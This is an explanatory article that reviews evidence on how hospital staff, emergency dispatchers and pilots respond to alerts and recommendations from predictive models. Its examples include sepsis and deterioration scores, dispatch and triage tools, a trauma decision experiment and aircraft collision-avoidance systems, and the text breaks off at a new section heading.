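Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used fixed weights, while hospitals train the second on their own patients. The second version performed better, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. But the positive predictive value was still low and the alert burden high, as expected when most patients don't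 have sepsis. The second version's inputs also include the medicines staff have given, so a high score may partly reflect what staff already suspected, in which case the alert gives them little new information.

The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), used at five hospitals, asked clinicians to confirm or dismiss each sepsis alert. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry et al., 2022) found that physicians and other senior clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. By comparison, staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model. Among patients with sepsis, those whose TREWS alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had antibiotics ordered almost two hours sooner than the rest.

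Another paper on TREWS, *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams et al., 2022), examined deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the model had flagged before they got antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, deaths were 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours. Because every patient had an alert, the study compares fast responses with slow or missing ones, rather than alerts with no alerts. A response can be slow because the ward is overwhelmed or because the patient's illness is confusing. Either could itself raise the risk of death, and adjustment can only account for recorded differences.

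*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a Korean trial in which a model flagged 2,906 ward admissions. Clinicians reassessed or treated just under half of those patients within 24 hours, and cardiac arrests were about half as common in that group as in the rest (1.06% against 2.07%). But the clinicians chose which patients to reassess, so this trial also can't separate the effect of the alert from the effect of their choices.

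### A model that calls the team itself

In all of these systems except Stanford's and TREWS, alerts reached the physician through a nurse. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, wanted alerts to pass through fewer people. It uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a different model from Epic's sepsis one, which scores each patient from 0 to 100. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, a committee spent part of 2023 studying how often the alerts went off, and for whom, and made them less sensitive. It then decided that alerts should bypass the bedside nurse and the attending physician, to save them work and avoid delay. When a score reaches about 60, the software texts the rapid response team.

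*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software sends no text if the patient is already getting intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

Nahass, Hanna and colleagues studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals and published the results in NEJM AI in July 2026. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports in its own summary of the study that deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals began using the system. The rapid response team was active in 37.5% of these patients' stays, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

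Normally a bedside nurse has to notice that a patient is getting worse, decide that it's serious enough to call the team, and make the call. She may delay because she is with someone else, is new, or worries that the team will think she is wasting its time. An automatic text to the team removes those reasons for delay, but it also bypasses her judgement at the first step. She may know, for example, that the patient's heart always races after physiotherapy. The false alerts she would have filtered out now go to the team, which has fewer people and a whole hospital to cover. Nurses may also come to rely on the software and become slower to call about patients it misses, a form of automation bias. We can't tell from the published figures whether that happened.

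The automatic step is easy to undo. The model texts staff, who then decide on treatment, so a wrong text leads only to an unneeded visit or a look at the chart. A text doesn't guarantee a visit, and more than 60% of the high-risk stays had no rapid response activation, no doubt partly because of the exceptions.

The system may well have caused some of the fall in deaths, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish that. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, which removed about a quarter of the apparent effect. Applied to the original death rate, the adjusted figure means roughly 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients. Activations rose by about 12 per 100 over the same period, so more than one in four of the extra activations would have had to save a life to explain the whole effect. That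 seems too high a success rate for bedside visits. Earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway could account for some of the effect, as could factors unrelated to the texts.

Several other changes could have contributed to the fall in deaths. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a 2024 news item from a nursing leaders' organisation, notes that the hospitals had also introduced a sepsis alert and started reviewing deaths to learn from them. They were moving to Epic's records software around the same time. RWJBarnabas Health credits a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the automatic texts. The definition of "high-risk" could also matter. If nurses started checking vital signs more often, they would catch more brief abnormal readings, and more patients with milder illness might be counted as high-risk. The death rate in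 that group would then fall even if no additional patients survived.

Pennic overstates the evidence when he writes that the steady number of intensive care transfers proves that early visits prevent unnecessary transfers. The number could also have stayed steady because many of the extra patients were never ill enough to move.

An older British study suggests that calling the rapid response team automatically may matter more than the model. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) tested a system that sent abnormal vital signs from two ward areas straight to the team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). This was also a before-and-after study, so it has many of the same problems. To find out what the automatic call adds, a hospital group would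 have to give every ward the same score and training, and have the software call the team on only some of them.

### Do the newer scores beat the old one?

If speed of response matters most, a simple score might do nearly as well as a complicated one. Edelson (2024) led a comparison of six early warning scores, some of them machine-learned. Inside Precision Medicine reports that NEWS, which a nurse can work out on paper, predicted deterioration better than the Epic Deterioration Index, which RWJBarnabas uses. Only eCART performed better than NEWS. Edelson helped develop eCART, so independent replication would be useful, but that doesn't explain why NEWS performed better than Epic's index.

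The largest comparison of these scores is a Danish study in The Lancet Digital Health, which was the source of reports in November 2026 that machine-learned scores help only high-risk patients. An earlier version, *Complex models, marginal benefits*, covers 2.16 million admissions to 15 hospitals. The researchers compared how well NEWS, simpler versions of it, and a machine-learning model that also used laboratory results and medical history predicted death within 24 hours. They reweighted the data to account for treatment, because a high score can otherwise look like a false alarm when staff rescue the patient.

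The machine-learning model had an AUC of 0.932, against 0.902 for NEWS, but its net benefit was equivalent to at most 1.8 extra correct predictions per 10,000 patients. A version of NEWS that dropped blood pressure and temperature but added age and sex had an AUC of 0.908, slightly above the original. This gain is less useful than it sounds, because old age helps predict death but is not something a nurse can treat.

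The final version breaks the result down by risk. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the machine-learning model added 0.9 correct predictions per 10,000 patients with a NEWS of 4 or less, and 78.1 per 10,000 with a NEWS of 7 or more. The difference is partly because very few low-risk patients die within a day, so even a perfect model could find only a few more of them. In the invented example, if 200 of the 1,000 patients were going to deteriorate instead of 20, the same model would give 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, and its positive predictive value would rise from 14% to 67%.

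Yesil recommends simple scores for low-risk patients and complex models for the rest. But the British rules already require an emergency response at a NEWS of 7, so a model that works best above 7 would mostly help staff decide which of several worrying patients to see first. That is useful when the ward is busy, but it isn't early warning. Staff also have to identify the high-risk patients before they can use the complex model on them. Among these patients, leaving out blood pressure and temperature led to 60.2 fewer correct predictions per 10,000, so a hospital that skipped those measurements to save time could miss the patients the complex model is meant for.

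The Danish study tested predictions of death within 24 hours, whereas Duke's model predicts deterioration more broadly. A warning about a patient who needs intensive care and survives would not count as correct in the Danish figures. The researchers also didn't send any alerts, so they couldn't measure how staff would have responded.

### More alerts or fewer

The best evidence that alerts save lives comes from a randomised trial of a system called CONCERN. The trial covered about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units, and researchers randomly assigned some of the units to use the system. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% in those units and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Random assignment addresses most of the alternative explanations that weaken the New Jersey study. CONCERN uses an unusual source of data, the notes and measurements that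 nurses enter. A worried nurse tends to check a patient more often than the rules require, so the system may work partly by alerting colleagues to that nurse's concern.

Some less rigorous studies had similar results. In *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, three Korean hospitals introduced a model at different times, and ward cardiac arrests fell by 21% and deaths by 15%. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports that patients flagged by an alert in London hospitals had 14% fewer deaths and a 35% higher chance of receiving antibiotics within an hour. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a New York study in which software generated alerts on four units but sent only some of them. This let the researchers compare flagged patients whose alerts were sent with flagged patients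 whose alerts weren't, though they didn't assign the groups randomly.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) compared Stanford patients whose Epic scores fell just above and just below the alert threshold, who should otherwise be similar. The combined rate of rapid response calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests was 10.4 percentage points lower among those just above it. Stanford counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome that the alert should prevent, whereas the New Jersey system was meant to increase rapid response activity. Both approaches can be sensible, since an early talk between nurse and physician may make an emergency call unnecessary, but they mean that an alert can't be judged by the number of calls.

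*Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units*, however, cites systematic reviews and randomised trials that found no clear benefit from NEWS and similar scores, and a 2019 review that warned they might even harm care. The paper argues that an alert only takes up staff time unless it tells them something they didn't already know and could act on. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* adds that the current version of NEWS produces many false positives, according to both published studies and clinicians.

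The two sides disagree mostly about whether staff will keep following up alerts as the number grows. In the invented example, the lower threshold flags 16 deteriorating patients and the higher one flags 12. Staff using the lower threshold would have to follow up at least 75% of alerts to find as many patients as they would by following up every alert at the higher one. If they followed up only 60%, they would make about 68 checks instead of 61 and find about 10 patients instead of 12. This assumes that staff skip alerts at random, but an experienced nurse could do better than that by skipping the right ones, and a tired nurse could do worse.

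By that measure, the 89% response to TREWS would leave room for a sensitive threshold and the 13% response to Epic's sepsis model would not, although staff don't always ignore the alerts they leave unacknowledged. The difference probably depends partly on who receives the alerts and what else they are doing. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* studied another sepsis model in emergency departments, where nurses passed about 55% of alerts on to physicians, who might have had 15 to 20 patients each. Physicians received fewer alerts because nurses sorted them first.

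Nurses at Duke Raleigh are now comparing the number of pages sent about patients with the number of notes they write about those patients. This should show whether a second or third page about the same patient leads to any action.

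## How do emergency teams use model outputs during an emergency?

Emergency teams have less time to consider a model's output than a ward nurse, who can often spare ten minutes to look into an alert about a deteriorating patient. In an emergency, staff are already making decisions while the model is still receiving data, so a correct output may come too late to change anything. Even when it comes in time, staff may act as they would have without it. The dispatcher who answers the emergency call is often the first person who can use such an output.

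### Alerts during the call

When someone's heart stops outside a hospital, the caller may be the only person who can start chest compressions. The dispatcher has to recognize the cardiac arrest from the caller's description, then explain what to do. In Copenhagen, a machine-learning model processed calls live and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far. Once the probability passed a threshold, the software could put an alert on the dispatcher's main screen.

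Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, randomly showed or hid these alerts in calls from September 2018 to December 2019. They analysed 654 flagged calls that were real arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't, a difference that chance could explain. Dispatchers in both groups took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest, while the model reached its threshold after about 1.4 minutes.

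The model therefore detected the arrest about 20 seconds before the dispatchers did, but they didn't use the extra time. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, while those for whom it was hidden recognised the arrest 22 seconds after it would have appeared.

False alerts are probably part of the reason. Across all the calls, the model's positive predictive value was 17.8%, while dispatchers' own suspicions of an arrest were right 55.8% of the time. A dispatcher who has learned that more than four in five alerts are false has good reason to keep asking questions, as she was already doing. The alert also gives her little new evidence, because it is based on the same conversation she is hearing. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) summarises a later analysis of the model's mistakes,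 which found that it often missed arrests when callers described symptoms misleadingly, reported normal breathing or struggled with the language. These problems can mislead dispatchers too.

The trial also had little room to show better recognition, because it covered only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of them. Obeying every alert could have added at most 9.5 percentage points, but the researchers had chosen the trial's size to detect a difference of 10. The result is consistent with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about seven points, so it's weak evidence that alerts can't improve recognition. The timing result is more convincing, because a saving of 20 seconds would probably have shown up in the averages.

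If dispatchers in both groups had seen and followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more full emergency responses to patients who weren't in cardiac arrest, or 28 for each extra arrest recognised, and raised the total number of ambulances dispatched by 2.7%. A city with ambulances to spare might accept that. It could then direct dispatchers to send help as soon as they see an alert and keep asking questions while help is on the way, a policy that a single dispatcher can't settle during a call.

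Lee and colleagues also describe a Swedish evaluation in which a model recognised cardiac arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. The lead is almost the same as in Copenhagen, but the Swedish study didn't test whether showing alerts makes dispatchers faster.

### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

Lee and colleagues searched for studies published up to August 2026 and found only one other randomised trial of AI in emergency dispatch, which dealt with a less urgent decision. In two Swedish regions, dispatchers sometimes have to choose which of several waiting low-priority patients should get an ambulance that has just become free. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested a model that marks the patient at highest risk. After the dispatcher selected the waiting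 patients and pressed a button, the software randomly showed or withheld the mark.

The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient who later had the highest NEWS, or tied for it. Dispatchers were correct in 68.3% of the 660 situations with the mark and 62.5% of the 585 without it. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time.

Unlike the Copenhagen alerts, this advice clearly changed what dispatchers did. They sent the ambulance to the patient the model recommended 80.9% of the time when they saw the mark, compared with 54.0% when they didn't. They also decided faster, taking a median of 96 seconds instead of 202, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance. The advice probably had more effect than in Copenhagen partly because the Swedish dispatchers asked for it at the moment they had to choose. It probably also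 helped that the ambulance was going to one of the patients anyway, so following a wrong mark didn't mean sending an extra vehicle, and that some dispatchers seem to have liked the tool enough to press the button again when the software withheld the mark.

The dispatchers' overrides don't seem to have caught the model's errors. If dispatchers had always followed the model's mark, they would have been correct 72.2% of the time. They overrode it in about 19% of situations, and their own choices there must have been correct about 20 percentage points less often than the model's. These figures judge correctness by NEWS, though, and a nurse may hear something on the phone that NEWS doesn't measure.

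The software showed a red mark when the model's confidence was high and an orange one when it was low, which indicated where an override was more likely to be justified. The patient the model chose had the highest NEWS in 78.5% of the red cases and 67.4% of the orange ones. Dispatchers followed the model almost equally often in both, 81.7% of the time for red and 80.3% for orange. Either they didn't notice the colour or they didn't know how to use it.

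The benefit is uncertain. The researchers stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because one of them needed the study for a doctoral thesis. The result only just reached statistical significance, and changing the random numbers used to fill in missing measurements could make it significant or not. Lee and colleagues rate the trial as having a high risk of bias and note "some concerns" for the Copenhagen trial.

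### At the triage desk

In triage, a nurse sorts patients arriving at the emergency department by how urgently they need care. A model can suggest a level of urgency from a patient's vital signs, complaint and medical history. The nurse can move a patient up the queue later, but a patient wrongly sent to the waiting room may get worse before anyone reassesses them.

In NEJM AI, Taylor and colleagues evaluated a triage tool across 174,648 visits to three emergency departments. iatroX, a software vendor that writes about clinical AI, reports that triage identified 83.1% of critical-care patients after the tool was introduced, up from 78.8%. The median time from arrival to a first care area fell from 12 minutes to 8. Departments that introduce a triage tool may also retrain staff or rearrange the queue, so the software may not account for all of the improvement. To judge oversight, it would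 be more useful to know how often nurses rejected the suggested triage level and whether the nurses or the tool was right when they did.

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), which Taylor also co-wrote, estimates what such a tool is worth to a hospital. The estimate varied greatly with the costing method. Three of the paper's eight authors work for the company Danaher Diagnostics, so estimates from people without commercial ties would be useful.

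Better detection usually brings more false alarms. A systematic review from October 2026, *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, compared AI-supported triage with conventional triage. According to *AI Triage Catches Deterioration But Triggers False Alarms* (Yesil, 2026), the reviewers calculated that for every 10,000 visits, AI support would prevent 12 to 38 missed cases of critical illness and cause 45 to 120 extra false escalations, in which staff treat a patient's condition as more urgent than it is.

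A department with 200 visits a day takes 50 days to reach 10,000, so it would have one or two extra false escalations a day and miss one fewer patient every one to four days. That doesn't amount to the surge that Yesil warns could overload trauma bays, and many departments would probably accept the trade. But moving one person up the queue moves others down, and on a crowded night that could matter more than the nurse's time. These figures are modelled, and the underlying studies' results varied widely. Most of the studies also didn't test their models on patients from elsewhere. Nurses' judgement could change the totals in either direction, since they might reject some false escalations or some correct ones.

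One trial reports a much larger benefit. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, randomly assigned 18,000 adults in equal numbers to an AI-supported system or one of two conventional ones. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with AI support than with the Manchester Triage System. This is hard to believe because triage mainly changes the order in which staff see patients, so most of the deaths under the Manchester system would have to come from getting that order wrong. The reported margin of error is also suspiciously narrow. If the figure is a simple comparison of deaths, a margin that narrow would need about 370 deaths among the 6,000 patients in the Manchester group, or 6%, which is far above the usual rate in a general emergency department. The result shouldn't count for much until someone explains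 the death rate or repeats the trial.

### Advice in the trauma room

A badly injured child needs decisions sooner than most patients at the triage desk. Team leaders hear the paramedics' report, then the examination findings, and begin deciding before they have heard everything. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated this in an online experiment to test their two displays, one that synthesized information and one that added recommendations to the synthesis. The participants were 34 physicians, 22 of them still in training, and one nurse practitioner, from six US hospital systems.

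Each participant worked through 12 cases based on real patients. For each case, a voice read out reports for about 90 seconds, and participants then had another 30 seconds. They had to decide, among other things, whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery. The researchers chose cases that risk models rated as borderline for one of these treatments, because advice is of little use in obvious cases.

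Participants had no AI support in three cases, the information synthesis in three, and the synthesis with recommendations in six. The synthesis filled in as the voice spoke, and the recommendations appeared only after the voice stopped. The researchers simulated the recommendations instead of using a working model, so that they could control the accuracy. Each participant received nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones, for an accuracy of 75%. The researchers warned participants that the system could make mistakes but didn't say how often.

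The researchers analysed 816 decisions after excluding one participant who had trouble with the videos. They compared the odds of a right answer, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and the 95% interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information synthesis against no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
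| Synthesis with recommendations against no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Synthesis with recommendations against synthesis alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Participants did better with recommendations than with no support. Without support, they got about 56% of decisions right. With recommendations, they got 64% right when they decided before the voice finished and 68% right when they decided afterwards. The synthesis alone may help a little or not at all. The interval in the last row includes 1, so the experiment doesn't establish that adding recommendations to a synthesis improves decisions.

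### Why most of the advice came too late

Participants had given about half of their first answers by the time they had heard the paramedics' report and the first vital signs, before any examination findings. Many then moved on to the next case without waiting for the recommendations. They did so in 103 of the 306 decisions assigned a correct recommendation and 31 of the 102 assigned a wrong one. In about a third of decisions, therefore, the participant never saw the advice whose effect the experiment was measuring.

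Most participants who did see the recommendation had already answered. They had given 66 wrong answers before a correct recommendation appeared, and they corrected only 15 of them. They also changed only two of the 31 right answers they had given before a wrong recommendation appeared.

It's therefore unclear how recommendations could have raised accuracy by around ten percentage points, since the 15 corrections are only 5% of the 306 decisions. Participants who hadn't answered yet may have gained something from the advice, but probably not enough to explain the rest of the increase. Part of the improvement seems to have come before the advice. Of the answers that participants settled on while the voice was still speaking, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 55% in those with the synthesis alone, although the displays were identical up to that point. The 64% leaves out answers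 that participants later corrected, which raises it by perhaps two points. The rest of the gap may be chance. The odds ratio of 1.80 probably overstates the effect of the recommendations themselves.

Late advice may still have made some participants think harder. Mastrianni and colleagues compare its effect to cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before accepting advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. One emergency physician said a recommendation that conflicted with their own view was useful even when wrong, "because it forces me to stop and think". A surgeon found such conflicts "discomfiting" and said they led to second-guessing.

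Physicians seem more willing to change their minds when they can see what the software has found. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed chest X-rays to 231 physicians in Turkish emergency departments. Some of the patients had a pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung that can become life-threatening. The physicians first judged each image alone, then saw it again with the software's output, which drew a box around any pneumothorax. They initially missed a pneumothorax in 339 readings, and after seeing the output they chose a CT scan in 211 of these (62%). In the trauma experiment, participants corrected only 23% of wrong answers after correct advice.

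Differences between the tasks help explain the gap. A physician can look inside the box that the software draws on an image and judge for herself, and a CT scan provides another check, whereas a recommendation to transfuse calls for treatment. The physicians reading images also had no countdown clock. Cırıl and colleagues used only images that the software had read correctly, so their study can't show whether the same physicians would have followed a box drawn in the wrong place. Their survey was also so confusing that 30% of answer pairs were logically inconsistent.

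### Early advice or well-informed advice

During a trauma resuscitation, the model gets most of its information when the team does, or later, whereas radiology software can finish analysing an image before the physician opens it. Giving trauma teams recommendations sooner would therefore mean basing them on less information, which makes them more likely to be wrong. Waiting for more information reduces that risk, but the team may have made up its mind by the time the recommendation arrives.

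A rough calculation helps to compare them. If everyone who is still undecided follows the advice, then

gain in accuracy = share of decisions still open × (accuracy of the advice − accuracy without it).

Suppose clinicians are right 56% of the time on their own. If advice after 30 seconds is right 65% of the time and 90% of decisions are still open, it raises accuracy by 0.90 × (65 − 56) = 8.1 percentage points. If advice after 90 seconds is right 80% of the time but only 25% of decisions are still open, it raises accuracy by 0.25 × (80 − 56) = 6 points. The later advice is better only if more than about a third of decisions are still open. All of the assumed percentages except the 56% are invented, and the calculation ignores the harm of delay, but it suggests that a hospital should find out when its teams make decisions before choosing when to show the advice.

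Early advice can also keep a team from starting on the wrong plan, such as preparing blood for a child who doesn't need it. Incorrect advice could cause that kind of mistake, and changing plans takes time.

Mastrianni and colleagues suggest helping the team decide whether to wait. Software could estimate how likely a CT scan is to change the recommendation, how long the scan will take and how the child's condition might change in the meantime. It could also show what nobody has measured yet. Their own synthesis marked abnormal findings but didn't show which findings were missing, so a team could have mistaken incomplete findings for reassuring ones.

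Some evidence suggests that a running synthesis helps people who take the time to read it. When participants had the synthesis, 65% of the answers they settled on after the voice finished were right, compared with 55% of those they settled on earlier. Without AI support, later answers were no better than earlier ones. But participants chose when to answer, and they may have handled different cases differently.

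### Overriding advice in front of colleagues

Participants disagreed about the recommendations, as pilots had in an earlier study of similar support. Eighteen said they had considered them and 12 said they had ignored them, some because nobody had told them how the system was trained. Several feared that if they overrode the software in real life, colleagues would distrust them or they could be sued. A surgical resident said that in a real case, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says", assuming that the system had learned from the best standard. Another resident thought overriding would be hard but possible, since physicians already learn to disagree with test results.

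The legal worry is greater if the hospital stores the recommendation in the patient's record. Suppose a physician overrides advice to transfuse and the child dies. A lawyer can find the advice in the record and ask why she ignored it. If she had followed wrong advice, she could at least have said that the software recommended it. She therefore has a reason to comply even when she trusts her own judgement more. Mastrianni and colleagues recommend that hospitals set out who may override the advice and what legal protection they have, with different rules for different team members if necessary.

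The participants worked alone on simulated cases, so they faced no consequences for overriding the advice. Physicians may be less likely to resist wrong advice when a senior colleague can see the same screen, or when they are junior and have to explain their decision afterwards. An experiment with whole teams could test this.

Participants worried much less about the information synthesis, which one resident called "pretty objective". That trust could be misplaced, because someone has to choose which findings the display highlights. Highlighting the wrong one can mislead a physician even if the display makes no recommendation she could disagree with.

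### When physicians stop opening the software

SHAKED is a decision-support system built on several large language models. A trial published in Nature Medicine followed 1,138 patients in a busy emergency department over four weeks, with the software available in one of two parallel units. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate and that the researchers found no adverse events. Physicians' use of the software still fell from 68% to 30% during the trial. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the software, but the difference could have been due to chance.

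Each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a physician would open the software by 28%. If a physician has a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. After four hours they are

1.5 × 0.72⁴ ≈ 0.40,

which is a chance of about 29%. After eight hours the chance is about 10%, assuming that every hour has the same effect.

Yesil attributes the fall from 68% to 30% over four weeks to fatigue, but physicians start each shift fresh, so tiredness within a shift can't easily explain it. The novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have learned which cases the software was useful for. The odds of their using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Even a decline within a shift could have causes other than fatigue. Physicians near the end of a shift may take on fewer new patients and spend more time finishing work on patients they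 already know, for whom they need less advice.

Low use of SHAKED is closer to under-reliance than to automation bias. If a physician never opens the software, her patient may lose the benefit of a correct output. But she has no wrong advice to follow, and the lack of a warning doesn't reassure her, because the software wasn't supposed to warn her unprompted. Her case differs from that of a dispatcher who dismisses a correct alert, because she hasn't seen any output to judge.

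Training physicians to question the software's output won't help if they aren't reading it, and making the software more accurate can do little when reviewers already approve of 99 outputs in 100. A quicker way to open the output might help. The hospital could also display it automatically, but physicians would then get advice they hadn't asked for, including late in the shift, when they seem least inclined to read it.

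## How do pilots use advice from on-board systems?

A pilot can hardly miss a collision warning, whereas physicians could leave SHAKED unopened. When two aircraft are converging, the crew may have half a minute to act, and airlines train pilots to obey the on-board system's instructions almost without thinking. When an engine fails or a passenger has a heart attack, the crew usually has minutes to choose an airport, which is long enough to compare a few or call the airline. Airlines train pilots to question the system's advice in these cases.

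### From "Traffic, traffic" to a climb or descent

TCAS is a set of if-then rules that engineers wrote by hand, not machine learning. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the software assumes both aircraft will keep flying straight at their current speeds. It then calculates when they will be closest and how far apart they will be at that point. If the time and the distance both fall below set limits, it issues an alert, which pilots call a traffic advisory, or a directive, which they call a resolution advisory.

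The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, says that the alert typically sounds 20 to 48 seconds before the aircraft are closest, and the directive 15 to 35 seconds before. When pilots hear the alert, they look for the other aircraft and prepare for a directive.

TCAS chooses a directive by projecting the aircraft's path if it climbs and if it descends, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the two aircraft, then the gentlest instruction in that direction that leaves enough. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

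The pilot should start the manoeuvre within five seconds of the TCAS directive, and respond within two and a half seconds if TCAS then reverses or strengthens it. The crew tells the controller "TCAS RA" as soon as they have time. The controller answers "Roger" and must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

A rough calculation shows why pilots get so little time to think. Suppose the directive comes 25 seconds before the closest point and tells a level aircraft to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. A pilot who reacts after five seconds has 20 seconds left and loses about 40 feet while the climb builds up, so the aircraft gains

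25 × 20 − 40 = 460 feet.

If the pilot spends five more seconds wondering whether the directive makes sense, the gain is only 25 × 15 − 40 = 335 feet. If the other aircraft stays level at the original height and the required distance is 400 feet, as in an example Katz and colleagues give, the delay leaves the two aircraft 65 feet too close.

Those extra five seconds wouldn't let a pilot check much either. The direction shown on the TCAS display can be wrong by up to 30 degrees, and a pilot who sees an aircraft outside can't be sure it is the one that triggered the directive. EUROCONTROL notes that most directives occur in the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off, partly because the software doesn't take into account that the autopilot is about to stop the climb. Pilots and controllers often call these directives a nuisance, but only later analysis of the recorded data can show whether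 they were right.

Pilots may refuse a TCAS directive if following it would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take priority over TCAS, so this exception also depends partly on a ranking of alarms fixed in advance. Engineers do most of the checking before the flight, by testing the rules on simulated encounters. According to Katz and colleagues, simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about eight when only one of the two aircraft has it.

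### How ACAS X computes its advice

TCAS has so many rules that a small change can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways its engineers struggle to foresee, even though rule-based software is supposed to be predictable. This has made it hard to reduce unnecessary directives as air traffic has grown. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, replaces most of the rules for choosing a directive with a large table of numbers.

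*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes how developers produce the table. They divide possible encounters into a grid of situations, each defined by the aircraft's speeds and relative positions. For every situation *s* and every possible piece of advice *a*, including silence, a computer calculates a value:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′).

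R is the immediate reward, which is negative for anything undesirable, such as a collision or an unnecessary directive. P is the probability that the encounter moves to situation *s′* at the next step. The last term is the value of the best advice in that situation. Since each value depends on others, the computer starts with a guess for each and recalculates the whole table until the numbers settle.

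In an invented example that looks only one step ahead, a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and a directive carries a penalty of 5. If the chance of a collision is 1 in 1,000 without a directive and 1 in 10,000 with one, the expected penalty is 10 without the directive and 5 + 1 = 6 with it, so ACAS X should issue it. If the chance without a directive is only 1 in 5,000, the expected penalty without one is 2, which is less than the 5 for issuing a directive, so ACAS X should not issue one. The real calculation also includes what might happen later, so waiting another second can turn out better than either alerting now or never alerting.

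All of this happens on the ground. In flight, the system estimates where the other aircraft might be, looks up the nearby grid points and blends their values. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) reports that the system can choose from 16 advisories plus "clear of conflict", and that it also uses some hand-written rules. ACAS X weighs several possible positions for the other aircraft, whereas TCAS uses a single best estimate.

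The ACAS X table comes from an explicit model of how aircraft move and how bad each outcome would be. Unlike the sepsis models, it wasn't trained on past cases to predict outcomes, and it doesn't learn in flight. ACAS X does share mathematical roots with some machine learning, and Katz and colleagues say that modern machine-learning techniques helped prompt the new approach.

*Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, from the UN aviation agency ICAO, cites simulations in which ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large aircraft, reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20% compared with TCAS and produced fewer unnecessary alerts. FlightGlobal reports that European rules have accepted ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS since March 10, 2025. The International Federation of Airworthiness says it is already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft as airlines renew their avionics. The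 pilot's job barely changes, because ACAS Xa uses the same set of vertical directives as TCAS, and crews report them to controllers as "TCAS".

### Why pilots follow TCAS over a controller

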